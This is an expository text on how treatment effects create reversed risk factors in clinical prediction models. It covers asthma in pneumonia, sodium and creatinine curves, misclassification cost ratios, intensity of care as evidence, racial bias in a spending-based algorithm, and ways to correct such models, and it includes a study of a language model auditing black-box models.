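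Some jumps have nothing to do with treatment. Chang and colleagues fitted several kinds of GAM to records of intensive-care patients and found a sharp drop in risk where a measure of how well the lungs take up oxygen equals 332. Healthier patients often had no measurement, and someone had filled the gaps with the average, 332. The EBM's curve for systolic blood pressure also dips near 175, 200 and 225, which Chang and colleagues attributed to doctors treating more aggressively above those values. But when they gave the same patients artificial outcomes that followed a smooth curve, the tree-based models' curves still showed a drop at 175 and a jump at 225. Splines, by contrast, smooth over real jumps. A jump in an EBM is therefore a reason to check the treatment records, but it is weak evidence of treatment by itself.

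### Sodium and creatinine in intensive care

Lengerich and colleagues looked at treatment records for two measurements. They fitted GAMs to intensive-care data from a Boston hospital, using three successive databases, MIMIC-II (24,509 hospital stays), MIMIC-III (27,349) and MIMIC-IV (76,540).

The normal range for sodium in the blood is 135 to 145 mEq/L. In all three collections, risk is low within this range and rises on either side of it, as doctors would expect. But risk starts to fall at 150, and patients above 155 have a lower risk than patients at 145. In the MIMIC-IV treatment records, patients start to receive more water and electrolytes at about the same level. Lengerich and colleagues conclude that doctors treat severe cases aggressively and mild ones too little. They warn that any accurate model trained on these data will learn that a very high sodium level is safer than a moderately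 high one.

With creatinine, the pattern has become stronger over time. In MIMIC-IV, risk is highest between 3 and 5 mg/dL and falls sharply at higher levels. Use of continuous renal replacement therapy, a slow form of dialysis for very sick patients, rises steeply at 3 mg/dL and again at 6. Lengerich and colleagues suggest that this therapy and closer monitoring brought the risk of the worst-affected patients below that of patients with healthy creatinine. They also suggest that giving such care to more patients with moderate levels could save lives.

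The sodium explanation fits the records better than the creatinine one. Risk begins to fall at about the same sodium level at which treatment begins to increase, whereas for creatinine, treatment first rises steeply at 3 mg/dL, where the range of highest risk begins. The therapy may have gone to patients who were already dying, or other illnesses may have mattered more. Patients on long-term dialysis could also account for part of the pattern. Their creatinine can be very high even when they are fairly stable, but a level of 4 mg/dL in someone whose kidneys worked normally a week earlier may indicate a life-threatening illness. Lengerich and colleagues mention chronic kidney disease as a case where ongoing treatment complicates the estimate of risk.

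In both cases the evidence is that two curves change at similar places. To show that treatment caused the fall, researchers would have to compare treated and untreated patients who were otherwise equally ill. Lengerich and colleagues acknowledge that establishing cause would take prospective studies, which follow patients forward from a planned start. They also note that intensive-care data may not represent other settings and that some jumps may appear only because too few patients had those values. The three MIMIC collections all come from one hospital system, so a pattern found in all three may reflect that system's practices.

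Other curves changed between collections. The steep rise in risk with blood urea nitrogen shrank, and jumps at ages 50, 55 and 60 smoothed out, although one at 80 remained. Lengerich and colleagues credit better care. This is plausible, but the curves alone are not enough to establish it.

A falling curve is also not a reason for doctors to raise the measurement. Lengerich and colleagues worry that an automated system might treat very high creatinine as a goal. People make this kind of mistake too. *Prediction or causality?*, a review of observational research, found that researchers in 14 of 47 prediction studies (30%) interpreted their predictors as causes, often by suggesting that changing them would improve patients' prospects.

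### Comparing the curves with written expectations

The statistical tests cannot find a reversed yes-or-no characteristic, so a reviewer needs to know whether each characteristic should raise or lower the predicted risk. Clinicians should write this down before they see the model, because they can easily think of a reason for a curve once they have seen it.

*Expert-Augmented Machine Learning* (2019) turned this comparison into a formal method, and *Expert-augmented machine learning for predicting extubation readiness* later applied it to decisions about when to remove children's breathing tubes. A program first learns rules that each describe a group of patients. Clinicians then rate how likely each group is to have the outcome, without using the data. The researchers rank the groups by the clinicians' average rating and again by the patients' actual outcomes, then subtract one rank from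 the other. In the study of children, they also divided the difference by the standard deviation of the clinicians' ratings, which gives more weight to groups on which the clinicians agreed. They then reviewed the groups with the largest differences.

In the 2019 study, which used intensive-care data, one large disagreement between the clinicians and the data led the researchers to notice that the rules did not account for whether the patient had a breathing tube. But the clinicians also seemed to overestimate the danger of being over 80 for patients who were otherwise in fairly good condition. A disagreement can therefore mean that the data are misleading or that the clinicians are wrong. *Towards an early warning system for monitoring of cancer patients* describes an earlier study of this kind, in which human review improved predictions on a separate sample of data but not on the test set.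 One would expect this if the experts had removed patterns peculiar to the original records.

For a GAM or GA2M, a reviewer could proceed as follows:

1. Ask several clinicians, separately, whether each characteristic raises or lowers the risk of a patient who does not receive the target treatment. They should also give a rough size for the effect and say how sure they are.
2. For each measurement, ask for the healthy range and whether risk should keep rising beyond it.
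3. Ask which conditions and values prompt doctors to treat.
4. Plot every curve with its error bars and the number of patients at each value.
5. List the terms with the wrong direction, the terms that are much weaker than expected, and any jumps or peaks outside the healthy range. Start with those that prompt treatment.
6. For each term on the list, check how the records code missing values, and refit the model without closely related characteristics to see whether the curve changes.
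7. Compare what remains with the treatment records, as in the sodium example.

The question about size is meant to help reviewers notice risk factors that treatment has weakened but not reversed. A reviewer who had written beforehand that asthma roughly doubles the risk would at least ask why its effect in the model was so small.

### Errors that a reader can miss

The procedure works only where clinicians already know whether a factor should raise or lower risk. For a new disease or an unfamiliar blood test, they may have no firm expectation and could mistake a reversed risk factor for a discovery. *Other design considerations*, another page of the guide on birth outcomes, quotes Schuit and colleagues, who made a similar point in 2013. They wrote that when nobody knows which direction to expect, a surprising result is not necessarily incorrect.

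A reversed risk factor can be hard to explain even when everyone notices it. The guide suggests caesarean sections as one reason why fever during labour can appear to protect babies from acid in the blood. Schuit and colleagues found other possible reasons in the same kind of data. Fever multiplied the odds of the outcome by 0.86 overall, but by 0.47 among women who had an epidural and by 3.16 among women who did not. The unexpected effect also disappeared when they changed the temperature that counted as fever. In a GAM without pairs, a reader would see only a small protective effect. A GA2M could reveal the difference between the two groups if its ten or so pairs included fever and epidural, and if the reader added that pair's points to the separate points for each.

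Correlated characteristics can hide an error. Suppose the pneumonia records also contained inhaler prescriptions, and the model gave +0.1 points for asthma and −0.4 for an inhaler. The asthma graph would look reassuring, but most asthma patients have inhalers, and they would score 0.3 points lower than similar patients with neither. Their score would be more than 0.3 points too low, because asthma itself adds risk. Caruana and colleagues warned in 2015 that adding or removing characteristics can change the curves for the others. A reviewer should therefore also compare whole predictions for typical patients with and without the condition, including the drugs and test results that usually come with it.

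The fitting method also affects a model's curves. Chang and colleagues fitted several kinds of GAM to ten datasets and found that the four best differed in average AUC by less than 0.002, yet their curves sometimes showed different patterns. In data on reoffending from a county in Florida, the standard EBM gave race a clear effect, while the version that chose the most useful characteristic at each step gave it almost none. The second model could still have picked up the effect of race through other characteristics.

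To check which curves were right, Chang and colleagues gave real patients artificial outcomes generated from five known models and measured how closely each method recovered the known curves. They scored the methods from 0 for the worst to 100 for the best and recorded each method's lowest score across the five models. On the pneumonia data, splines scored 3.6 and the EBM 40.0, although their AUCs on the real outcomes were almost identical (0.852 and 0.853). Two other methods scored above 60. Chang and colleagues recommend tree-based GAMs overall. Caruana, a co-author, has long promoted these models, which makes the study's evidence of their faults more persuasive. A reviewer with access to the data can fit two kinds of GAM and treat any disagreement between their curves as unresolved.

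### Whether people notice faults in practice

Experiments give little evidence that seeing how a model works helps people spot its mistakes. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports a series of randomised experiments with 3,800 participants, some of whom saw a model's inner workings while others saw a black box that gave the same predictions. Participants were better at anticipating the predictions of a clear model with few inputs. But seeing the workings made them worse at noticing and correcting a large mistake, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

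Jabbour and colleagues tested clinicians with deliberately biased models. The Hospitalist reports that they randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see a model's predictions with explanations and 231 to see them without. The participants diagnosed patients with acute respiratory failure in nine written cases. Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023) reports that an ordinary model with explanations raised diagnostic accuracy by 4.4 percentage points, while a biased model lowered it by 11.3, and that explanations did not prevent the harm. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the explanations plainly showed the biased models relying on irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80.

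These explanations were post hoc, meaning a separate method produced them to explain a finished model's predictions. Other studies have also found that such explanations add little. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, 86 intensive-care doctors chose drug doses, and an AI's suggested dose influenced them no more when it came with a list of important factors. The doctors' reports of how useful they found the explanations did not match how much the explanations had influenced them. A review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with a model's predictions, and to 88.5% when they also saw which parts of the image had influenced the model. The further gain was not statistically significant.

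The clinicians in these experiments made decisions about one case at a time, often with a prediction already in front of them. None were asked to search a model's curves for reversed risk factors. People who review a model before it goes into use have more time and a specific question to answer, so they may do better. Still, the results are a good reason not to rely on doctors at the bedside to find reversed risk factors.

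### Checking a model that nobody can read

In an experiment reported in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) found that an auditor can detect most reversed risk factors from a model's predictions alone. This weakens one argument for the position Rudin took in an influential 2019 article, that developers should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of trying to explain black boxes.

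Liu and Yang trained four kinds of model, including an EBM and a neural network, to predict two outcomes after a stroke, using data from a large international trial. They then made 24 flawed copies. In eight of these, they reversed a risk factor by subtracting twice its effect, so that an effect of +0.5 became −0.5. GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI, audited each copy three times and was not told which flaw it contained. It could submit data for invented patients and receive the predicted log-odds, but it had no access to the inside of the model.

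| Auditor | Reversed risk factors found | What the auditor had |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | 7 of 8 | predictions, and a request to look for three kinds of problem, including wrong directions |
| Purpose-written script | 8 of 8 | predictions, and a list of ten risk factors with known directions |

The script, which needed no artificial intelligence, checked whether each factor on the list lowered the model's predictions on average. A developer can do the same with any black box by running each patient through it twice, with and without the condition. The clinicians' written expectations are therefore just as useful for a black box as for a GAM. The Pittsburgh team could have checked its neural network this way with a list covering asthma, chest pain and chronic lung disease.

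The language model worked without a list, but it raised many false alarms. Only 22 of its 113 checkable reports of a wrong direction passed a check of the factor's average effect. It also listed problems in 21 of 24 audits of models with no planted flaw. Most of its reports concerned small steps, and it made more reports about the EBMs, whose curves consist of steps, than about any other kind of model. *Data Science with LLMs and Interpretable Models* (2024) had earlier proposed having a language model read the graphs of a GAM one at a time, and asked it for surprising patterns in the pneumonia model's creatinine curve. Liu and Yang point out that this line of work had not tested whether the surprises held in new patients.

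Real reversals may be harder to find than planted ones. The language model missed only the smallest planted reversal, which had an average effect of 0.29 points before Liu and Yang reversed it. In the pneumonia data, asthma lowers the log-odds by about 0.22. In practice, treatment may also weaken dozens of risk factors in the same model to different degrees.

Querying has a further weakness that a GAM avoids. Changing asthma from "yes" to "no" and nothing else can create patients who hardly exist, such as people without asthma who take several asthma drugs, and the model's predictions for them may mean little. Chang and colleagues cite work by Hooker and Mentch showing that some common ways of summarising a black box are particularly misleading when its inputs are strongly related. An average can also hide a dangerous exception, since a neural network might raise the risk for asthma patients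 overall but lower it for young ones. In a GAM without pairs, the asthma term is the same for everyone. Both auditors in Liu and Yang's study found all eight groups of patients for whom the researchers had planted a low prediction, but those predictions were a full point too low, more than four times the size of the asthma effect.

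## Using cost and intensity of care as evidence

If a reviewer suspects that a group's risk looks low because of the care it received, records of that care, including what it cost, can help test the suspicion. In machine learning, however, "cost" often means a penalty that developers attach to a wrong prediction, and the Pittsburgh researchers used the word in both senses. The penalties gave them a more cautious model but could not reveal the asthma error. Records of care can point to such an error, although they also reflect who can get care.

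### The cost of a wrong prediction

If a model outputs probabilities, developers can make it more cautious by lowering the cut-off below which a patient counts as low risk. The Pittsburgh rule learner, RL, output only "low risk" or "high risk", so Ambrosino and colleagues had to learn a new set of rules for each level of caution. They set that level with a misclassification cost, a weight that makes one kind of error count for more than another.

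| | Patient survived | Patient died |
|---|---|---|
| Model predicted low risk | 0 | k |
| Model predicted high risk | 1 | 0 |

Here k is the cost ratio. With k = 10, one death among patients labelled low risk counts as much as ten survivors labelled high risk. If FP is the number of patients who died after a low-risk prediction, FN is the number who survived after a high-risk prediction, and N is the number of patients, then

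average cost = (k × FP + FN)/N

With k = 1, this is the ordinary error rate.

After RL generated its rules, a second program, Optimizer, rated each one using the cost ratio and the rule's performance on the training patients. It put the best rule at the top of a list and rated the others again, giving more weight to patients whom the listed rules had classified wrongly. After ordering the rules this way, it calculated the cost of using no rules, only the first rule, the first two, and so on, and kept the set with the lowest cost. When rules disagreed about a patient, the program added up the strengths of the rules on each side and chose the side with the larger total. It classified a patient as high risk if the totals were tied or no rule covered the patient.

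The team ran Optimizer once for each cost ratio, starting at 1, and stopped when higher ratios no longer made the low-risk label more reliable. The table gives some results for the 4,352 test patients, 451 of whom died.

| Cost ratio | Share labelled low risk | Deaths among them | Death rate among them | Survivors labelled high risk | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.9% | 422 | 9.8% | 18 | 89.9% |
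| 4 | 86.4% | 243 | 6.5% | 385 | 85.6% |
| 10 | 67.2% | 88 | 3.0% | 1,063 | 73.6% |
| 20 | 45.5% | 35 | 1.8% | 1,958 | 54.2% |
| 30 | 34.9% | 15 | 1.0% | 2,395 | 44.6% |
| 80 | 6.6% | 1 | 0.3% | 3,615 | 16.9% |

The most accurate model is nearly useless for deciding whom to send home because it labels almost everyone low risk. It classifies only 11 more patients correctly than a rule that labels everyone low risk. In the published results, the lowest ratio that met the clinicians' 1% target for deaths among patients labeled low risk was 30.

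That model is wrong about more than half the patients because it labels 2,395 survivors high risk. Accuracy counts each of these as a full error, although a doctor who followed the prediction would only keep in hospital a patient who could perhaps have gone home. At a ratio of 30, where each death labeled low risk counts as much as 30 survivors labeled high risk, this model's weighted error total is 30 × 15 + 2,395 = 2,845, compared with 30 × 422 + 18 = 12,678 for the most accurate model. The ratio was set to reach the 1% target, so it does not mean that the clinicians valued one death at 30 unnecessary admissions.

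A model with reliable probabilities would not need to learn new rules for each ratio. For a patient with a risk of death p, a low-risk label has an expected cost of kp and a high-risk label has an expected cost of 1 − p. The low-risk label is therefore cheaper when

p < 1/(k + 1)

For k = 30, the cut-off is about 3.2%. The average risk of patients below the cut-off is lower than that, so a ratio of 30 can produce a group with a death rate of 1%.

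### Why no cost ratio reveals the asthma error

When Ambrosino and colleagues introduce the cost matrix, they describe the more heavily penalised mistake as recommending home treatment for a patient who should be in hospital, for example in the opinion of experts. Their data contained no such opinions, so in the experiment this mistake was a low-risk label for a patient who died in hospital. If intensive care saved an asthma patient, a low-risk label for that patient counted as correct, and a higher cost ratio could not penalise it.

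The records of the invented hospital from the earlier sections show 65 deaths among the 1,000 asthma patients and 765 among the 9,000 others. Without intensive care, there would have been 200 and 900. The table gives the lower-cost label for each group as the ratio rises.

| Cost ratio | Recorded deaths: with asthma | Recorded deaths: without asthma | Untreated deaths: with asthma | Untreated deaths: without asthma |
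|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | low risk | low risk | low risk | low risk |
| 6 | low risk | low risk | high risk | low risk |
| 12 | low risk | high risk | high risk | high risk |
| 20 | high risk | high risk | high risk | high risk |

At a ratio of 12, the penalty for labelling the asthma patients low risk is 12 × 65 = 780, less than the penalty of 935 (one for each survivor) for labelling them high risk. For the other patients, the penalty is 9,180 for the low-risk label and 8,235 for the high-risk label. A model trained on recorded deaths would therefore recommend sending home only the patients with asthma. Raising the ratio restricts the low-risk label to the groups with the lowest recorded death rates, but a reversed risk factor can put patients with a dangerous condition in those groups, so a high ratio does not reliably protect against this error.

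### Comparing predicted risk with the care each group received

Hospital records usually contain measures of intensity of care (how much care a patient received), such as intensive-care admission, length of stay, procedures and spending. A reviewer can compare these with the model's predictions for each group of patients. If a group has a low predicted risk of death but received much more care than other patients, the care may have produced the low risk.

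The figures in the next table are invented, though the asthma row uses the same death rate and intensive-care use as before.

| Group | Predicted risk of death | Received intensive care | Average stay | Average spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma | 6.5% | 90% | 11 days | $28,000 |
| Under 50, no other illness | 1% | 4% | 4 days | $7,000 |
| Heart failure | 18% | 45% | 9 days | $20,000 |
| Advanced dementia | 25% | 5% | 5 days | $8,000 |
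| All patients | 8.5% | 27% | 7 days | $14,000 |

Only the asthma patients had both below-average risk and above-average care. The younger patients received little care and seldom died, so their risk may really be low. Heart failure is dangerous even with a lot of care. The model probably understates its untreated risk, but a reviewer would not mistake it for a protective factor. Patients with advanced dementia often died without intensive care, perhaps because they or their families had declined it.

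Sicker patients generally receive more care, so it is fairer to compare patients with similar predicted risks. For example, a developer can check whether, among patients with a predicted risk of death between 5% and 8%, those with asthma went to intensive care more often than those without. With a generalized additive model (GAM), the developer can also fit a second model that predicts intensive-care admission from the same characteristics, then look for any that lower the predicted risk of death but raise the predicted chance of intensive care.

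Comparing spending with predicted risk is better than comparing it with who died. *Predictive modeling of US healthcare spending in late life* (Einav, Finkelstein and colleagues, 2018) examined how spending by Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for older people, was distributed by predicted mortality. Einav and colleagues note that a quarter of Medicare spending occurs in the last year of life. People often interpret this as waste, but that presumes knowledge of who will die when.

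A warning from this check has more than one possible explanation. Doctors may have sent asthma patients to intensive care out of caution, although most would have recovered without it. The formula for risk under current care is u(1 − t(1 − r)), where u is the untreated risk, t is the share of patients treated, and r is the relative risk with treatment. Hospital records can supply t but not r. If 90% of the asthma patients received intensive care and 6.5% died, their untreated risk was 20% if the care cut risk to a quarter, 11.8% if it halved the risk, and 6.5% if it had no effect. A developer needs other evidence of how well the treatment works to choose among these figures.

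The check can also miss an effective treatment that is cheap. Statins add little to the cost of a patient's care, and antibiotics cost no more when given a few hours earlier. If asthma patients in the Pittsburgh data did well because they sought help sooner, their stays may even have been shorter and cheaper than average. Early deaths can also lower the totals, because a patient who dies on the first day has a short and often inexpensive stay. Reviewers should therefore look at intensive-care admission and spending per day as well as the totals.

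The check is still mostly a proposal. Lengerich and colleagues did something similar when they compared risk curves for sodium and creatinine with treatment records, but they could not independently confirm which falls in risk came from treatment. There seems to be no published estimate of how many reversed risk factors such a comparison finds or how many factors it wrongly flags. Researchers could measure both in simulated patients whose untreated outcomes they know.

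The Pittsburgh team had suitable data in the PORT cohort for comparing the care of patients with and without asthma. The records showed which patients had asthma, which had needed intensive care for it in the past year, the length and cost of each hospital stay, and the reason for any intensive care. Cooper and colleagues used all this information to train a model in 2005, but their paper does not make the comparison.

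### Counting intensive care as a bad outcome

Developers can also make intensity of care part of the outcome the model predicts. Ambrosino and colleagues had assumed that patients with a low risk of death would also do well on other outcomes, such as complications and return to normal activities. They planned to check this in the PORT cohort. Cooper and colleagues later predicted dire outcomes in that cohort: death, severe complications, and intensive care for listed reasons such as respiratory failure.

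Of the 686 test patients, 79 had a dire outcome.

| What happened | Patients |
|---|---|
| Death, with or without the other events | 34 |
| Intensive care for a listed reason, but no death or severe complication | 27 |
| Severe complication, but no death or listed intensive care | 14 |
| Severe complication and listed intensive care, but no death | 4 |

The composite outcome partly corrects the asthma problem, because a model of death alone would have classified 45 of these 79 patients as having good outcomes.

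How much of the error it corrects depends on which intensive-care patients count. In the invented hospital, intensive care saved 135 of the asthma patients. The next table is based on the assumptions that every death counts and that everyone who died in intensive care was admitted for a reason that counts.

| Intensive-care patients who count | Outcome rate with asthma | Outcome rate without asthma |
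|---|---|---|
| Only those who died | 6.5% | 8.5% |
| Those who died and those whom intensive care saved | 20% | 10% |
| A third of the patients in each group | 32% | 14.7% |
| A fifteenth of those with asthma, a third of those without | 8% | 14.7% |

If the composite counted exactly the patients whom intensive care saved, its rates would equal the untreated risks. Developers can't identify those patients from records, so they have to rely on the reason for admission. Cooper and colleagues counted only emergencies. This excludes patients admitted only for close monitoring, but it also misses those whom early intensive care kept from becoming emergencies. In the last row, doctors admit most asthma patients before their breathing fails, so asthma again appears to lower the risk.

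A composite also mixes the patient's condition with doctors' decisions. In the 2005 study, the definitions of several severe complications included treatment. For example, worsening kidney function counted if the patient needed dialysis or a transplant, and a collapsed lung counted if doctors put in a chest tube. Equally ill patients may have fewer of these outcomes if their hospital has few intensive-care beds or if they refuse invasive treatment. The composite also gives a death the same weight as a successful stay in intensive care, which matters to a doctor deciding how much risk is acceptable at home.

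The composite also fails to capture the effect of ordinary hospital care. The model was meant to help with admission decisions, but oxygen and intravenous antibiotics on a general ward may prevent a patient's respiratory failure. That patient has no dire outcome under the composite, even though going home might have been dangerous.

### A network that also learned to predict costs

Cooper and colleagues also used intensity of care in training their best model, a neural network. They used multitask learning, in which a network learns to predict several related outcomes at once. Alongside dire outcomes, the network learned to predict

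- the total cost and length of the hospital stay
- whether the patient received care at home or in hospital
- the use of intensive care or heart monitoring, and the reason for intensive care
- the numbers of various complications
- how many days passed before the patient resumed household activities.

These were meant to give the network more information about how ill each patient had been. Two patients may both avoid a dire outcome, but the one who stayed in hospital for three weeks was probably at greater risk than the one who left after two days. These measures could not be inputs, because nobody knows them when deciding whether to admit a patient. But all the predictions share the network's middle layer, so what the network learns about length of stay can improve its predictions of dire outcomes.

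The network's AUC of 0.863 was not significantly higher than a standard network's 0.854. With only 100 training patients, the gap was much wider, at 0.830 against 0.726. Some of the gain may have come from another new technique, training the network to rank patients instead of predicting yes or no, so the figures do not measure the value of the cost data alone.

Multitask learning is unlikely to remove a reversed risk factor. If asthma patients had long, expensive stays, the shared layer might learn to associate asthma with severe illness. But the output for dire outcomes is still trained to match the recorded dire outcomes, so if asthma patients had fewer of them, the model would still learn that asthma lowers risk.

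The paper's estimated saving of about $1.5 billion a year also depends on the recorded outcomes. It is the product of 1,256,000 annual emergency visits for pneumonia, a 16.6-percentage-point reduction in admissions, and the $7,096 difference in cost between inpatient and outpatient care. The reduction is a net figure, because the network would have sent home 132 test patients who were admitted and admitted 18 who were sent home. We can work out what happened to each group from the paper's figures.

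| | Network recommended home | Network recommended hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors treated at home | 262 patients, 2 dire outcomes | 18 patients, 3 dire outcomes |
| Doctors treated in hospital | 132 patients, 3 dire outcomes | 274 patients, 71 dire outcomes |

The 18 patients in the top right are the best evidence that the network could improve care, because three of them (16.7%) had a dire outcome after doctors had sent them home. Overall, 1.3% of the patients whom the network would have treated at home had a dire outcome, but the 132 in the bottom left did worse. Even with hospital care, 2.3% of them had a dire outcome, compared with 0.8% of the 262 whom doctors had also sent home. These two percentages are based on five events, so the difference could be due to chance. Still, the estimated saving depends on these 132 patients doing as well at home as they did in hospital.

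### When spending reflects access to care

Spending depends on how ill people are and whether they can get care. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for programmes offering extra nursing support and primary care appointments. The algorithm predicted each patient's medical spending in the following year, on the assumption that people with higher spending needed more help. The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White insured patients at a large academic hospital.

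The scores predicted spending about equally well for both groups. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, average spending the next year was $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. But Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, where the health system automatically identified people for the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, spending was $1,801 a year lower for Black patients than for White patients.

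A count of diagnoses may also miss illness in people who seldom see a doctor, so Obermeyer and colleagues compared laboratory results and blood pressure too. They found that Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same score. They discuss several possible reasons for the lower spending on Black patients, including transport, work and childcare, distrust of the health system, and discrimination by doctors, but they did not measure how much each contributed.

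The researchers then trained three new models on the same patients, each to predict a different outcome. The next table describes the 3% of patients with the highest scores from each model.

| Outcome predicted | Share of all spending | Share of all active chronic conditions | Proportion who were Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total spending | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Spending on emergency visits and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
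| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the outcome that the algorithm predicted nearly doubled the proportion of Black patients in the highest-risk group. The algorithm's manufacturer confirmed in its own data on 3.7 million people that Black patients were sicker than other patients with the same score. It then worked with the researchers to try an outcome that combined health and spending, which reduced this gap by 84%.

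These findings limit how well intensity of care can identify a reversed risk factor. Suppose the asthma patients in the invented hospital fall into two equally ill groups, each with a 20% risk of death if untreated. In the group with good access to care, 90% receive intensive care and 6.5% die. In the group with poor access, 40% receive it and 14% die. The first group's low death rate and high spending would prompt a warning, but the second group's higher death rate and lower spending would not. A model that used spending as a measure of need would give the first group priority, although it already receives more care.

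A well-insured group may also have low mortality and high spending because its members have many tests and planned operations. If a developer raised their predicted risk to account for this care, the model would direct still more care to them. A warning from the check should therefore be investigated, not corrected automatically. Reviewers should also repeat the comparison separately for groups with different access to care, such as patients with different insurance or from different hospitals.

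Admission to intensive care for a stated medical reason is probably a better measure than total spending, but it can also be biased. *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine*, a review, warns about outcomes that measure access instead of disease and notes that pulse oximeters have given systematically biased oxygen readings across racial groups. If doctors use these readings to decide who has respiratory failure, an outcome that counts intensive care admissions for respiratory failure may contain the same bias.

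Later studies have tested possible remedies on the problem Obermeyer and colleagues found. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes AEquity, a tool that helps developers choose between outcomes such as total spending and chronic conditions. The study reports that the tool could identify the least biased outcome using a sample of 1,024 patients.

Some developers have only spending as an outcome to train on. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, found that giving such a model fewer predictors can help. Using a synthetic version of the hospital data that Obermeyer and colleagues released, they trained two models to predict future spending. One used 150 predictors, including past spending, race, sex and age, and the other used only the 128 that described current health. The smaller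 model identified more of the patients who would have at least three chronic diseases the following year, however many places the programme had, and it also selected more Black patients.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues also proved more generally that, under certain mathematical conditions, leaving out a characteristic improves predictions of the true outcome if, given the model's other predictors, the characteristic is related to the recorded outcome in one direction and to the true outcome in the other. Asthma in the invented hospital is an example, because it lowers the recorded risk and raises the untreated risk. If a model trained on recorded deaths uses only asthma as a predictor, leaving it out gives everyone a predicted risk of 8.3%, and the root-mean-square error against the untreated risks falls from 4.5 to 4.0 percentage points. But 8.3% is still far below the asthma patients' untreated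 risk of 20%, and the developer would need to know from another source that asthma is dangerous before deciding to leave it out.

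## Correcting the model

A developer needs information beyond the recorded deaths to correct a reversed risk factor. This information can come from physicians, from patients who did not receive the treatment, or from trials. Corrections range from changing one number by hand to modelling years of treatment decisions, and the more complex ones are not always safer.

### Editing a term

In logistic regression, the developer can type in a new weight for asthma. A generalized additive model (GAM) built from boosted trees stores each curve as a list of cut-offs and heights, so the developer can change the heights. Caruana and colleagues suggest either setting the asthma term in their pneumonia model to zero or redrawing its graph so that asthma raises the predicted risk. Each term in a GAM of this kind averages zero across the training patients, so removing one leaves the average prediction almost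 unchanged.

In the invented hospital, 6.5% of asthma patients die under current care and 20% would die without intensive care. For the other patients, the figures are 8.5% and 10%. Setting the asthma term to zero gives everyone a predicted risk of about 8.3%. Asthma then no longer lowers a patient's place in the queue for care, but it does not raise it, even though asthma patients' untreated risk is more than twice the prediction. The average prediction is also too low, because it matches the recorded death rate of 8.3% rather than the 11% who would die without intensive care.

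Redrawing the graph requires a number. The physicians in Pittsburgh could say that asthma was dangerous, but the model also needs to know how dangerous, and that depends on how much the treatment had helped. Rearranging the earlier formula for risk under current care gives the untreated risk u:

u = observed risk/(1 − t(1 − r))

Here t is the share of the group that received the treatment, and r is the relative risk with treatment. The next table applies the formula to both groups and converts the difference into a weight for asthma.

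| Assumed relative risk with intensive care | Untreated risk with asthma | Untreated risk without asthma | Asthma weight (log-odds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no effect) | 6.5% | 8.5% | −0.29 |
| 0.75 | 8.4% | 8.9% | −0.07 |
| 0.5 | 11.8% | 9.4% | +0.25 |
| 0.25 | 20% | 10% | +0.81 |

Every edited weight therefore implies a treatment effect. With these records, a positive weight makes sense only if intensive care cuts the risk of death by more than about 31%. A developer who redraws a curve should work out the treatment effect it implies and ask the clinicians whether they believe that effect.

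Besides correcting the weight to +0.81, the developer would have to raise the constant b₀ from −2.38 to −2.20, because the constant reflects the care that patients without asthma received. With only the weight corrected, the model predicts 17.3% for asthma patients and still predicts 8.5% for the others.

Caruana and colleagues did not test whether either edit brought predictions closer to untreated risk. Editing also corrects only the errors someone has noticed, so the model still gives too little weight to any risk factor whose association with the outcome was weakened by treatment but not reversed.

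### Removing the variable, the patients or their outcomes

Some developers may prefer to change the training data and refit the model, most obviously by deleting the asthma variable. If asthma is the only predictor, the model again predicts 8.3% for everyone. In real data, other variables can act as proxies for asthma. Suppose that 90% of the asthma patients and 5% of the others have an inhaler prescription, and that the inhaler itself does not affect who receives intensive care or who dies. A model that uses inhaler prescriptions instead of asthma predicts 7.2% for patients with one and 8.5% for patients without. Most of the asthma patients are again ranked as lowest risk, and the model no longer contains an asthma term that a reviewer could question.

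Setting the term to zero in a finished model avoids this shift, but a correlated term may already contain part of the error. With either repair, the developer should also check the terms for inhalers, asthma drugs and lung tests.

Another option is to leave asthma patients out of the training data. If a doctor then enters an asthma patient, the model predicts 8.5%, based only on what it learned from other patients. This option is reasonable only if the software gives no prediction for anyone with asthma and leaves those decisions to the doctor.

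Developers could also relabel all the asthma patients as deaths. Caruana and colleagues mention this option but object that it confuses care with death. In the invented hospital, relabelling them all raises their predicted risk to 100%. Relabelling only those who received intensive care gives 92%, the same figure as a composite outcome of death or intensive care. To get 20%, the developer would have to relabel exactly 135 survivors, which requires knowing the correct risk beforehand. False deaths also distort the model's other terms. If asthma patients tend to be young, for example, the model will start to associate youth with higher risk.

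### Learning from patients who went without treatment

Of the invented hospital's 1,000 asthma patients, 100 did not receive intensive care, and 20 of them died. Of the 7,200 other patients who did not receive it, 720 died. A developer who excludes all treated patients gets a risk of 20% for asthma patients and 10% for the others, which are exactly their risks without intensive care. A developer who keeps everyone, adds treatment as a predictor and then sets it to "no" gets the same result if the model lets the effect of treatment differ between the groups.

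Both methods work here because patients within each group went to intensive care at random. In a more realistic version, half of the asthma patients have severe pneumonia, with an untreated risk of 35%, and half have mild pneumonia, with an untreated risk of 5%, so the average is still 20%. Doctors send 480 of the 500 severe cases to intensive care and 420 of the 500 mild ones.

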